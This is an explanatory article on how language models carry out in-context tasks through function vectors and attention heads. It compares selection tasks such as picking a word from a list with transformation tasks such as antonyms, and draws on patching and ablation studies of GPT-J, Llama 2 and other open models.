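# How language models pick an item from a list: function vectors and attention to position

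## In-context learning, attention heads and function vectors

In-context learning is a language model's ability to infer a task from examples in its prompt and perform it, with no change to the model's weights. For example, a user writes a few pairs of inputs and answers, adds one more input, and lets the model supply the missing answer. In 2023, two groups of researchers found that a single vector inside the model can carry much of the information about the task, and that this vector can make the model perform the task on a prompt with no examples. One of the groups called it a function vector.

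Here are two prompts with five examples each.

| | Antonyms | Last word of the list |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Example 1 | hot → cold | plum, river, coat → coat |
| Example 2 | tall → short | tin, horse, lamp → lamp |
| Example 3 | early → late | salt, window, frog → frog |
| Example 4 | full → empty | drum, leaf, boat → boat |
| Example 5 | loud → quiet | ink, tower, glove → glove |
| Query | big → | bread, stone, wheel → |
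| Correct answer | small | wheel |

The prompts have the same form, but the answers come from different places. "Wheel" is one of the three words in the query, so the model only has to pick it out. "Small" appears nowhere in the query, so the model has to produce it from what it learned in training. In a selection task, such as giving the last word of a list, the answer is already in the input. In a transformation task, such as giving an antonym, the model must produce the answer from the input. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023) calls selection tasks extractive and transformation tasks abstractive. The boundary is a little rough, since the paper counts capitalising a word as abstractive, and also a multiple-choice quiz whose answer is the letter of one of the printed options.

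### The parts of a transformer

All the models in these experiments are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector for each token, which at the start represents that token alone. Every layer then adds something to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and later layers read from it what earlier layers wrote. The most important place to watch is the final token, the last token of the prompt, because the model predicts the answer from the residual stream there. If $\mathbf{h}_\ell$ is the residual stream at the final token after layer $\ell$, then

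$$\mathbf{h}_\ell = \mathbf{h}_{\ell-1} + m_\ell + \sum_j a_{\ell j}$$

where $m_\ell$ is the output of the layer's feed-forward part and $a_{\ell j}$ is the output of its $j$-th attention head.

The feed-forward part works on each token separately, so it cannot move information from one token to another. It multiplies the token's vector by a matrix, applies a non-linear function to the result, multiplies by a second matrix, and adds the output to the stream.

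Attention heads do the fetching. From the residual stream at the current token $i$, a head computes a query $q_i$, a vector that encodes what the head is looking for. From each token $j$ it computes a key $k_j$, which encodes what that token offers for a match, and a value $v_j$, which holds the information to copy. The formula in Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, comes to this for one head:

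$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_h})}{\sum_{n \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_n / \sqrt{d_h})}, \qquad a_i = \Big(\sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j\Big) W_O$$

Here $d_h$ is the number of entries in each query and key vector, and the matrix $W_O$ brings the result back to the size of the residual stream. The fraction on the left is the softmax function. It turns the match scores into positive attention weights that add up to 1, so more attention to one token means less for the others. With three tokens and equal scores, each gets a weight of a third. Adding 3 to one score raises that token's weight to about 0.91 and lowers the other two to less than 0.05 each.

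The sums run only over tokens up to $i$. This restriction, called causal masking, prevents a token from drawing on later ones, so the vector at "bread" in the query above cannot depend on "wheel". The final token can draw on the whole prompt.

Many models represent word order with rotary position encoding, which rotates each query and key by angles proportional to the token's position before the model takes their dot product. Only the difference between the two rotations affects the dot product. *Rotary Offset Features in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that position therefore changes the score only through the distance in tokens between query and key.

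Attention weights and residual streams recorded during a model's run show only what correlates with its answer. To find out what causes the answer, researchers use activation patching. They run the model on one prompt and save an internal value, such as the output of one attention head. Then they run the model on a second prompt, replace the corresponding value with the saved one, and let the model compute everything after that point as usual. If the prediction on the second prompt changes, the replaced value had a causal effect on it.

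### Extracting a function vector

In a crude first version of the idea, Todd and colleagues average the entire residual stream at the final token over many antonym prompts, then add the average to the stream of a prompt that has a single word and no examples. When they do this at layer 12 of GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, 28 layers and 16 heads per layer, the model produces the antonym 24.3% of the time. So the stream at the final token holds information about the task, presumably mixed with much else. They then look for the heads that put the task information there, leaving out the feed-forward parts because only attention moves information from the examples to the final token.

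Their prompts mark each input with the letter Q and each answer with the letter A, followed by a colon, and the last A has nothing after it. For a task $t$ they take a set $P_t$ of 100 prompts with ten examples each, keeping to prompts on which the model ranks the right answer first. They average the output of every head at the final token:

$$\bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j} = \frac{1}{|P_t|} \sum_{p \in P_t} a_{\ell j}(p)$$

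GPT-J has 448 heads, and most of these averages will have little to do with the task. To sort them, Todd and colleagues make another 25 prompts per task and shuffle the answers, so that "hot" might go with "quiet" and "tall" with "cold". A shuffled prompt still shows what sort of word the answers are. It no longer shows the rule that connects them with the inputs. The researchers run the model on a shuffled prompt $\tilde p$, patch in the average output of one head, and measure the rise in the probability of the correct answer $y$:

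$$\mathrm{CIE}(a_{\ell j} \mid \tilde p) = f(\tilde p \mid a_{\ell j} := \bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j})[y] - f(\tilde p)[y]$$

In this formula $f(\tilde p)[y]$ is the probability that the model gives to $y$ after the prompt $\tilde p$, and CIE stands for causal indirect effect. If "small" has a probability of 0.10 after a shuffled prompt and 0.15 once the average of some head is in place, the effect of that head on that prompt is 0.05. Averaging over the shuffled prompts $\tilde P_t$ of each task, and then over the set of tasks $\mathcal T$, gives each head its average indirect effect:

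$$\mathrm{AIE}(a_{\ell j}) = \operatorname*{mean}_{t \in \mathcal T} \Big( \operatorname*{mean}_{\tilde p \in \tilde P_t} \mathrm{CIE}(a_{\ell j} \mid \tilde p) \Big)$$

Individual heads have small effects. The strongest head in GPT-J has an average effect of about 0.053. In the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's open Llama 2 family, the maximum is about 0.037, though that model has 5,120 heads.

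The procedure averages over all the tasks, so it produces one ranking of heads, and every task gets the same heads. These tasks are all transformations. For GPT-J there are 18, the ones on which the model, given ten examples, scores higher than it would by always giving the most common answer. No selection task was used for the ranking, so the function vector for "last word of the list" consists of the outputs of heads that Todd and colleagues chose for their effect on transformation tasks.

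The function vector for task $t$ is the sum of the averages of the top-ranking heads, the set $\mathcal A$:

$$v_t = \sum_{a_{\ell j} \in \mathcal A} \bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j}$$

For GPT-J, $\mathcal A$ has ten heads, since on most tasks accuracy levels off at about that number, although some tasks keep gaining from more. Todd and colleagues use 20 heads for the smallest Llama 2 and 100 for the largest. To apply the vector, they add it to the residual stream at the final token, about a third of the way up the model:

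$$\mathbf{h}'_\ell = \mathbf{h}_\ell + v_t$$

That means layer 9 of 28 in GPT-J and layer 26 of 80 in the largest Llama 2. They change nothing else, and the remaining layers process the altered stream as usual.

Some of the ten heads are well above layer 9 (one is in layer 24), so adding the vector at layer 9 delivers their contribution earlier than the model would. Todd and colleagues justify this by the additive structure of the residual stream, which gives nearby layers a common vector space. That argument is weaker for layers as far apart as 9 and 24, but they also tested adding each head's average at the head's own layer. Without examples in the prompt, this gave about the same accuracy on most of the six tasks, but did worse on English to French and better on the past tense. The choice of heads could also be improved. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and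 Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) selects heads by how far their outputs deviate from a mean-field approximation, instead of searching for them by patching, and compares the two methods.

A function-vector head is an attention head whose output has a large causal effect in conveying the demonstrated task. In prompts with examples, the ten such heads in GPT-J attend mainly to the answers inside the examples. Induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it, have a similar attention pattern. To test whether they are the same heads, Todd and colleagues fed GPT-J repeated sequences of random tokens and measured how much attention each head paid from a repeated token to the one that had followed its first occurrence. Three of the ten heads had high average attention weights, of 0.49, 0.56 and 0.31. Other heads with a large causal effect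 did not show the pattern on random text, so the two groups overlap but are not identical.

### Results on six transformation tasks

The main test covers six tasks: antonyms, capitalisation, country capitals, English to French, past tense verbs and plural nouns. Todd and colleagues added each task's vector in two settings, one where the prompt had ten examples with shuffled answers and one where it had only the query in the usual format. The table gives the average accuracy over the six tasks.

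| Model | Shuffled examples | Shuffled examples, with vector | No examples | No examples, with vector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | 39.1% | 90.8% | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX (20 billion) | 32.5% | 90.7% | 6.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 (70 billion) | 52.3% | 96.5% | 8.2% | 83.8% |

The columns without examples are more informative because the prompt doesn't indicate the task. The word "big" alone could call for a definition, a translation or a rhyme, so only the added vector indicates that the model should answer "small". Averaged over the same six tasks, GPT-J reaches 57.5% without examples when the sum over ten heads is added, but only 9.5% with the crude method of adding the average of the whole residual stream. The other information in the full stream seems to interfere with the task.

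These percentages are out of the queries that the model answers correctly after ten examples. Including the other queries changed the GPT-J results very little. When an answer spans several tokens, the researchers scored only the first.

The vector also works in text unlike the prompts it came from. Todd and colleagues put words into ordinary sentence openings, such as one that begins to define a word, and let GPT-J write five more tokens. For that opening, the antonym appeared in 55.2% of continuations with the vector and 1.5% without it. Across 20 other prompt formats, average accuracy without examples on the six tasks was 40.0% with the vector and 6.2% without it, though the results varied widely by format. The method fails on some transformation tasks. In GPT-J, the vectors for synonyms, the sentiment of a film review, an athlete's sport and lowercasing a first letter had little effect.

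Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023) independently found much the same thing in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*. They ran models with and without examples, then replaced the whole residual stream at the final token in a middle layer of the run without examples with the stream from the run with examples. This preserved about 80–90% of the models' in-context accuracy. With neither examples nor the patch, the models reached only 10–20% accuracy.

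### Triggering a computation or boosting likely words

Todd and colleagues argue that a function vector triggers a computation that later layers carry out. They argue against two simpler explanations. One is that the vector for capital cities only raises the probability of capital cities in general, and the model then favors "Paris" because "France" is already in the prompt. The other is that the vector is a fixed offset between words, like the direction in word-embedding space that leads from "man" to "woman".

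Against the fixed offset they use antonyms. Suppose that adding a vector $v$ to the embedding of "big" gave "small", and that adding it to "small" gave "big". Then

$$w_{\text{big}} + v = w_{\text{small}}, \qquad w_{\text{small}} + v = w_{\text{big}}$$

and substituting one equation into the other leaves $2v = 0$. The offset would have to be zero and the two words identical. One might object that a model never needs to land exactly on a word, only to make it the most likely one. The argument survives this. If $v$ goes straight through to the output, it shifts the score of "small" relative to "big" by the same amount whichever word is in the prompt. Left to itself, a model that tends to repeat the query word prefers "big" after "big" and "small" after "small", and one constant shift cannot reverse both preferences. Yet the antonym vector does work on a vocabulary full of such pairs. Todd and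 colleagues found the same with longer cycles. With the vector for "next item", GPT-J answers "Sunday" with "Monday", "December" with "January" and "z" with "a", three cases in which the unaltered model just repeats the query.

To test the boosted-words reading, the researchers passed each function vector through the model's output step to see which words it boosts. These words often fit the task. The capital-city vector gives Moscow, Bangkok, Paris, London and Madrid, and the past-tense vector gives past-tense verbs, but the English-to-French vector gives nonsense. The researchers then used optimisation to construct new vectors that boost the same words by the same amount as the originals, and used these as function vectors on prompts without examples.

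| Task | Original vector | Matched on top 100 words | Matched on whole vocabulary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Antonym | 48.2% | 4.8% | 39.6% |
| Capitalise | 70.5% | 5.7% | 51.5% |
| Country to capital | 83.2% | 58.1% | 29.0% |
| English to French | 44.7% | 4.8% | 42.0% |
| Present to past | 19.7% | 4.4% | 6.8% |
| Singular to plural | 47.0% | 23.3% | 27.4% |

Matching the top 100 words fails almost completely on four of the six tasks. For capital cities it recovers a good part of the effect, so the boosted-words reading is partly right for that task. In the last column, the vectors matched on the whole vocabulary come close to the originals on antonyms and French. It is hard to tell whether this supports the deflationary view, because matching all of the roughly 50,000 tokens largely determines a vector with only a few thousand dimensions.

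More direct evidence comes from the words whose probability rises once the vector is in place. With "South Africa" as the query, the capital-city vector raises the log-probability of the first piece of "Pretoria" by 4.7 and that of "Johannesburg" by 4.2. London and Moscow, which score highly when the vector is decoded on its own, gain only 1.3 and 1.1. With "Syria", Damascus gains 4.9 and London 2.2. Something in the model must combine the vector with the country, because a vector that only boosted a fixed list of capitals would raise the same cities for both queries.

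The vector's effect at different layers supports the same conclusion. On the six tasks, the effect is strongest when the vector is added in early and middle layers and falls to nearly nothing in late ones. In the largest Llama 2, the drop comes after about layer 48 of 80. Every layer adds to the residual stream, so a vector that acted directly on the output would work from any layer, including the last. The layers between the insertion point and the drop must therefore do something with the vector that the top layers cannot.

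*Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) still described how such vectors work as poorly understood. When the task is to give the opposite of "big", the obvious candidate is a feed-forward layer that produces "small" from the word and the task together. When the task is to pick "wheel" from "bread, stone, wheel", the answer is already in the list, and the vector could change the queries of later attention heads so that they retrieve it.

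## Function vectors taken from list-selection tasks

If the function vector for "last word of the list" works by redirecting later attention heads, it should stop working when researchers add it above those heads. Besides their transformation tasks, Todd and colleagues assembled a set of selection tasks. They extracted a function vector for each and added it at one layer after another in GPT-J and in two sizes of Llama 2. In Llama 2, the vectors lose much of their effect when added in the upper layers. In GPT-J, they work about equally well at every layer, which is hard to reconcile with the redirection explanation.

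### Selection by position and by meaning

Most of the selection tasks use comma-separated lists of three or five words. In the position tasks, the model has to give the first, middle or last word, whatever the words are. In the category tasks, it has to give the only word of a certain kind, such as the one fruit or colour among animals, or the one verb among adjectives.

| | Last of three | Fruit among animals |
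| --- | --- | --- |
| Example 1 | candle, road, spoon → spoon | goat, cherry, otter → cherry |
| Example 2 | cloud, nail, basket → basket | fig, mole, crow → fig |
| Example 3 | pen, valley, shoe → shoe | seal, wasp, lemon → lemon |
| Query | horse, plum, rabbit → | horse, plum, rabbit → |
| Correct answer | rabbit | plum |

Both columns end with the same query, so the model can tell only from the examples whether to answer "rabbit" or "plum". The answers to the fruit task are all fruits, so a vector could partly succeed at that task just by making fruit words more likely. This would not work for "last word", where the answers don't need to have anything in common.

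Three more datasets come from CoNLL-2003, a standard benchmark for finding names in text. The model reads a sentence and has to give the person, location or organisation in it, depending on the dataset. It again selects by meaning, but from running text. Todd and colleagues kept only sentences with exactly one name of the relevant class, because a sentence with two would have two right answers.

It isn't always clear which meaning the examples convey. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) had a Llama model with 405 billion parameters write instructions for the same tasks from examples. For the task of finding a concept among four objects, some of its instructions were to pick the word that is not a noun, others to pick an adverb or adjective, and others to pick a verb. A vector extracted from such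 examples might therefore encode a part of speech rather than the category in the dataset's name.

### Accuracy with examples in the prompt

Choosing a word at random from the list gives the right answer a third of the time on lists of three and a fifth of the time on lists of five. Todd and colleagues tested GPT-J and the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 27 selection datasets, varying the number of examples. Accuracy generally rose with more examples. They plot the results as curves, without a table of values.

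Both models do no better than a random pick when asked for the alphabetically first word of a list. Todd and colleagues left out tasks with chance-level accuracy. Alphabetical order differs from the other criteria because whether a word comes first depends on every other word in the list, whereas "plum" is a fruit in any list.

The averages that Davidson and colleagues report make it possible to put a floor under the accuracy of the smallest Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters. They used 50 datasets, nearly all of them from Todd and colleagues' collection, and 27 of the 50 are selection tasks: 24 with lists and the three with names in sentences. With ten examples this model averages 74.0% over all 50. Even if it scored 100% on the other 23, its average on the selection tasks would be

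$$\frac{50 \times 74.0 - 23 \times 100}{27} \approx 52\%$$

The real figure must be higher, because the other 23 datasets include tasks such as counting the letters in a word. Half of the 24 list datasets have three words per list and half have five, so picking at random would average about 27% accuracy. Llama 2 can clearly infer a selection rule from examples, even though the alphabetical tasks lower its average.

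### Accuracy with a vector and no examples

Todd and colleagues report that GPT-J, given no examples, extracts the right item much more often with a function vector than without one, but the unaltered model is a poor baseline for selection tasks.

One reason is that a model without instructions may copy from the list. When given only "Sunday", GPT-J answers "Sunday", and if it treats a list the same way, it will start by repeating the first word. Only the first token is scored, so this would count as a success on "first word of the list" even if the model went on to repeat the whole list.

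A second problem arises where the unaltered model does badly, because even a vector that conveyed only "answer with a word from the list" would seem to have a large effect. On lists of three, it would raise accuracy from near zero to about a third. A vector's accuracy can show that it carries a particular rule only if it is higher than the accuracy of both a random pick and a fixed habit, such as always copying the first word. Such a habit would be right roughly 30% of the time across the whole collection of list tasks.

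Todd and colleagues report the mean accuracy with vectors on 34 tasks besides their six main ones: 46.1% for GPT-J and 74.2% for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. Their GPT-J plots cover 18 transformation tasks, including the six main ones, and 22 tasks that are mainly selection, so the 34 should consist of 12 transformation tasks and those 22. If the mixture is the same for Llama 2, even 100% accuracy on all 12 transformation tasks would require an average of about 60% on the other 22 to reach 74.2% overall. This rough estimate is about twice the accuracy expected from simply copying some item from the list, so in the largest Llama 2 the vectors do seem to convey which item to take.

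The GPT-J results are less convincing. If the 12 transformation tasks averaged 57.5%, like the six main ones, the other 22 tasks would average about 40%. The vectors had little effect on four of the 12, and counting those four as zero would raise the estimate for the 22 to about 50%. The model is probably doing some real selection, but general copying could account for a good part of the score.

These percentages are also out of the queries that the model answers correctly after ten examples, and for selection tasks this filter could make the vector look more effective than it is. If a model falls back on the first word whenever it is unsure, lists in which the fruit happens to come first will pass the filter more often than other lists, and the same habit will produce correct answers on them in the test without examples. Todd and colleagues found that the filter made little difference, but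 they checked this on their main results, which are for transformation tasks.

The tendency to copy a word from the list seems to vary among newer models. Davidson and colleagues report that the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters averages only 7.7% accuracy over the 50 datasets without examples or instructions. Even if all its correct answers fell on the 24 list datasets, it would average 16% there, which is too low for a model that usually copies a word from the list. The base version of Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters scores 15.3%, which would allow up to 32% on the list datasets, so it may still usually copy a list word.

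### How the effect depends on the layer

Todd and colleagues also plotted accuracy without examples against the layer at which they added the vector.

| Model | Transformation tasks | Selection tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-J (28 layers) | Strong in early and middle layers, then a drop about two-thirds of the way up | Roughly flat, with many tasks peaking in the middle |
| Llama 2, 13 billion (40 layers) | Strong in early and middle layers, then a drop around layers 20 to 25 | Stronger in earlier layers, weaker in later ones |
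| Llama 2, 70 billion (80 layers) | Sharp drop after layer 48 | Often a sharp drop around layer 48 |

A vector added at one layer can affect only later computation. In GPT-J, about two-thirds of the model is still to run at layer 9, but only two or three layers, with 16 heads each, are left at layer 25. If the vector for a list task still works at layer 25, either one of those few heads retrieves the right word, or the vector works without changing where any head attends. The second could happen if earlier layers have already copied the list's words to the final token, and the vector only makes the model favor one of them.

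In the fruit task, the vector could plausibly make fruit words more likely. The model would then pick "plum" over "horse" and "rabbit" without any change in attention.

It doesn't work for position, for much the same reason that a fixed offset cannot produce antonyms. Let $L_1$ be the list "bread, stone, wheel" and $L_2$ the list "wheel, stone, bread", and let $s(w \mid L)$ be the score that the unaltered model gives to the word $w$ after the list $L$. Leaving aside the final normalisation, a vector added at the very top raises the score of each word by a fixed amount $c(w)$, whatever the list. To get the last word right on both lists, it needs

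$$s(\text{wheel} \mid L_1) + c(\text{wheel}) > s(\text{bread} \mid L_1) + c(\text{bread})$$

$$s(\text{bread} \mid L_2) + c(\text{bread}) > s(\text{wheel} \mid L_2) + c(\text{wheel})$$

Adding the two inequalities cancels every $c$ and leaves

$$\big[s(\text{wheel} \mid L_1) - s(\text{bread} \mid L_1)\big] + \big[s(\text{bread} \mid L_2) - s(\text{wheel} \mid L_2)\big] > 0$$

Each bracket is the lead of the last word over the first in the unaltered model. So the last word must already be ahead, and the vector adds nothing to that lead. A vector for "first word" would need the first word to be ahead instead. Both can't be true of the same model, so no two vectors acting directly on the output can make it give the last word of these lists in one case and the first word in the other.

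If GPT-J's accuracy is high on both tasks up to the top layers, something in those layers must combine the vector with information about position. This could be a late attention head, or a feed-forward layer if the words copied to the final token retain some information about their place in the list. Alternatively, the curve may be flat because much of the accuracy comes from general copying, which a vector might encourage from almost any layer. GPT-J's modest average is consistent with this explanation.

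The fall in the largest Llama 2 is easier to reconcile with redirected attention. On many tasks the vector has largely stopped working by layer 48, even though about 32 layers remain, with some 2,000 attention heads. The components that respond to it must therefore be mostly in earlier layers, and they could be middle-layer heads that fetch the chosen word. But the vectors for transformation tasks stop working at about the same layer of the same model, so the drop shows where the model uses the vector but not whether the vector redirects attention or triggers a feed-forward computation.

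### Heads chosen on other tasks

Todd and colleagues built all these vectors from heads that they had ranked on transformation tasks, so a head that matters only for selection would be left out. They found that the strongest heads in GPT-J are fairly consistent across tasks, but that comparison also covers only transformations. Heads chosen this way still convey selection rules, which is encouraging, and a better choice of heads might convey them more accurately. The layer profiles are less certain because they describe only one sum of head outputs. A sum that included heads specific to selection might have a different profile, especially in GPT-J.

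Ranking the heads on selection tasks by the same procedure would give high scores to heads that signal only "the answer is in the list", alongside any that signal "take the last one". The procedure scores heads on prompts with shuffled answers. A shuffled antonym is still the opposite of some word, just not of the one beside it, but shuffling the answers in list tasks produces examples such as "candle, road, spoon → basket", where the answer isn't in the list. On such prompts, a head that signals only that the answer is in the list would make the right word far more likely. A fairer control would give each example a random word from its own list.

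Davidson and colleagues did include selection tasks in their ranking, which covers every dataset on which a model beats chance. They mainly wanted to find out whether a model represents a task the same way when the prompt describes it as when the prompt demonstrates it. To extract a vector from instructions, they took the five instructions that worked best for each task and averaged the heads' outputs over 100 prompts that used them. Instead of shuffling examples, they replaced the instruction with random tokens, Wikipedia text or an instruction for another task, each matched to the original in length and in the probability the model assigns to it. They then ranked the heads by patching, as before, and kept the top 20.

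In the best models, these vectors raised accuracy on prompts without examples from below 20% to above 50%. The heads were mostly different from those the ordinary procedure finds. The two sets of 20 heads shared only four in the 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 and seven in the 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2. Adding both vectors usually worked better than adding either one. In some models, however, adding the same vector twice did nearly as well, so part of the gain may come simply from adding a larger vector. The vector for "last word" thus depends on how the prompt presents the task, and a vector extracted from examples may capture only part of what the model can use.

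Davidson and colleagues report their vector accuracies as averages over all tasks, so their results don't show whether selection tasks behave differently from transformation tasks in newer models. They also use a single layer depth for all tasks in each model, which is about a third of the way through the model in the main results and the depth that is best on average in the additional results. They note that different types of task might do best at different depths, which their analysis doesn't reflect.

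A more recent way of choosing heads could get round the borrowed ranking, though so far it has no results on lists. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* starts from what a head usually does. In the prompts for this test the final token is a colon. From a large body of text, the method estimates how much attention the head pays on average from a colon to each type of token, and what it copies from each type on average. Together these give a predicted output $\hat a_{\ell j}(\text{:})$. The difference between the head's average output on prompts for task $t$ and this prediction is

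$$r^{\,t}_{\ell j} = \bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j} - \hat a_{\ell j}(\text{:})$$

The method ranks heads by the length of $r^{\,t}_{\ell j}$ and injects the differences, whereas Todd and colleagues inject the full averages. It needs no shuffled prompts and only one run of the model per prompt. It can also choose heads separately for each task, so the heads for a selection task would no longer depend on a ranking from antonyms and capitals.

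The tests used GPT-J and the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, an open Google model. Each task had 60 query-answer pairs, which the researchers split three times into 20 for extraction and 40 for testing. Heads chosen by this method transferred the tasks about as well as heads chosen by patching. But all six tasks were transformations: antonyms, capitals, past tense, a country's language, a country's currency, and English to French.

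The method would have its own version of the copying problem on lists, because the commas and the repeated format can change a head's output, as the rule does. Average outputs on "first word" prompts might therefore be a better baseline for "last word" prompts than average outputs on general text, since the two kinds of prompt can use the same lists and differ only in which word the examples pick out.

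## Which parts of the model selection and transformation depend on

Adding a function vector to a model can show that the vector is enough to trigger a task, but not which parts of the model the task depends on. Researchers look for those parts by ablation, which means disabling a component and measuring what the model can no longer do. Removing the upper feed-forward layers ruins transformation tasks but does much less harm to selection tasks. Ablating attention heads separates the two kinds of task less cleanly, and few of these ablations involve selection by position.

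### Removing feed-forward layers

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, removed feed-forward layers from GPT-J, BLOOM (an open model with 176 billion parameters), and four sizes of GPT-2. They used two tasks, each with one version that called for selection and one that called for transformation.

The first task gives one solved example, then lists coloured objects, such as a brown sheet of paper and a red fidget spinner, and asks for the colour of one of them. Its two versions differ by one character, the first letter of the example's answer. If that answer is "silver", the model should answer "brown", which it can copy from the list, but if it is "Silver", the model should answer "Brown", which is not in the prompt. The second task asks for the capital of a country, and in its selection version the prompt states the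 answer before the question.

The researchers removed feed-forward layers a few at a time, starting from the top, and left the attention heads in place. Removing 24 of these layers from BLOOM, which hold 39 billion of its parameters, lowered accuracy on the coloured objects task by 17% in the selection version and by 73%, to 1%, in the transformation version. The 73% must mean percentage points, since a relative drop of that size would put the intact model's accuracy below 4%. On both tasks and in all six models, the transformation version failed long before the selection version.

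General damage to the model would have hurt its performance on both versions. The capital cities are a weaker comparison than the coloured objects, because stating the answer makes the question much easier, and a model can take more damage and still do an easy task. Both versions of the coloured-objects task require the model to find the right colour.

The model seems to lose the ability to capitalise its answer. In the 24-layer GPT-2 Medium, Merullo and colleagues replaced the outputs of the top third of the feed-forward layers with one fixed vector that capitalises words. Accuracy on the transformation version rose from 4.5% to 29.5%, compared with 41% for the intact model. The rest of the model must still have been finding the right colour much of the time, lacking only the step from "brown" to "Brown".

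The test above left BLOOM's lower feed-forward layers in place, so it doesn't show that selection can work without any feed-forward layers. The lower layers could prepare information that selection uses, for example by recording at the word "paper" that the paper is brown.

### A fixed vector for recalling a capital

To see what the upper feed-forward layers contribute, Merullo and colleagues applied the model's output step to the residual stream at the final token after each layer. This gives the word the model would predict if it stopped after that layer. The table shows the top prediction in GPT-2 Medium for the capital of Poland, with layers numbered from 0.

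| Layer | Model must recall the capital | Prompt states the capital |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14 | St | St |
| 15 | Poland | St |
| 16 to 18 | Poland | Warsaw |
| 19 to 23 | Warsaw | Warsaw |

When the model has to recall the answer, "Poland" leads for several layers before "Warsaw" abruptly replaces it. When the prompt contains the answer, "Warsaw" takes the lead three layers earlier, and "Poland" never leads. Averages over all the countries show the same difference.

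In this example the switch to "Warsaw" comes from the feed-forward part of layer 19. If $\tilde{\mathbf x}$ is the residual stream just before it and $\mathbf o_{\text{city}}$ is its output, then

$$\tilde{\mathbf x}_{\text{Poland}} + \mathbf o_{\text{city}} = \mathbf x_{\text{Warsaw}}$$

Merullo and colleagues propose that $\mathbf o_{\text{city}}$ doesn't depend on the country, so that adding the same vector to a stream that represents "China" would give "Beijing". They tested this on nonsense prompts that repeated three random words and a country, stopping where the country was due next. Such a prompt leads the model to predict the country, such as "China", and gives it no reason to name the capital. When they replaced the outputs of feed-forward layers 18 to 23 with $\mathbf o_{\text{city}}$, the correct capital became the top prediction in 21.3% of cases. A vector for capitalising words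 succeeded in 53.5%, and one for the past tense in 7.8%.

The vectors helped more often than these figures suggest, since the typical rank of the correct capital rose from about 10th to about 3rd. But for 37% of countries the vector had no real effect. In GPT-J, the capitalising vector worked well and the other two were much weaker. The mechanism also seems limited to one-to-one relations. When GPT-2 Medium had to name the language of a country or the nationality of a person, the input, unlike "Poland", did not become the top prediction before the answer did.

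Todd and colleagues' argument against a fixed offset for antonyms concerned the function vector, which they add about a third of the way up the model. The vector $\mathbf o_{\text{city}}$ may look like the same kind of offset, but it is the output of a feed-forward layer near the top. The two vectors could work together if the function vector causes feed-forward layers near the top to produce something like $\mathbf o_{\text{city}}$, though neither group tested this.

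A fixed vector added so close to the output boosts the same capitals whatever the country is, so the stream for "China" must already favor Beijing over Warsaw. Before the researchers add anything, the correct capital typically ranks 10th among some 50,000 tokens, which suggests that it does. One of the errors also fits this explanation. With Armenia as the country, the altered model answered "Vienna", as if the vector had boosted capital cities in general.

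Merullo and colleagues place the switch from input to answer about two-thirds of the way up a model. In GPT-J, function vectors for transformation tasks lose their effect at about the same depth, while those for selection tasks keep theirs. Both results would make sense if the feed-forward layers at that depth carry out the transformation and selection doesn't depend on them, though general copying could also explain the selection results.

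### Disabling function-vector heads and induction heads

Feed-forward layers can't move a word from the list to the final token, so selection must depend on attention heads. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) ablated function-vector heads and induction heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Four were GPT-2 models, one was the smallest Llama 2, and seven were from Pythia, a family of open models with published training checkpoints.

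To score a head for induction, they used the same kind of test as Todd and colleagues, with 50 random tokens $r_1, \dots, r_{50}$ followed by the same 50 again, $r'_1, \dots, r'_{50}$. The score is the average attention weight from $r'_i$ to $r_{i+1}$:

$$S_I = \frac{1}{50} \sum_{i=1}^{50} \alpha_{r'_i \to r_{i+1}}$$

They averaged this over 1,000 random sequences. For the function-vector score, they used Todd and colleagues' patching test on prompts with shuffled answers. They scored the heads on 26 of their 45 tasks and tested the ablations on the other 19, so that the test tasks didn't influence which heads were chosen.

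The top 2% of heads by function-vector score are mostly different from the top 2% by induction score. The two sets don't overlap at all in seven of the 12 models, and the overlap is 5–15% in the rest. But the two scores are correlated. In most models, the function-vector heads have higher induction scores than about 90–95% of all heads, and the top induction heads rank about as high on the function-vector score. A researcher who ablates many induction heads will therefore also remove some function-vector heads, and might mistakenly attribute the effect of removing them to induction.

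To control for this, Yin and Steinhardt excluded the top 2% of function-vector heads when they ablated induction heads, and vice versa. They ablated between 1% and 20% of a model's heads by replacing each head's output with its average over all the tasks. This keeps what the head usually contributes and removes whatever is specific to the current task.

In models with more than a billion parameters, ablating induction heads with this control lowered accuracy about as little as ablating random heads. Ablating function-vector heads still lowered accuracy substantially, and the gap between the two effects widened as the models got larger. In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, the two effects were similar.

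Earlier work credited induction heads with in-context learning partly because it measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, rather than how well it infers a task from examples. Yin and Steinhardt found that in models with more than 345 million parameters, ablating induction heads affects the earlier measure more than ablating function-vector heads does, though the difference shrinks as models get larger. Induction heads help a model use a long text, but this doesn't mean they are important for inferring a task from ten examples.

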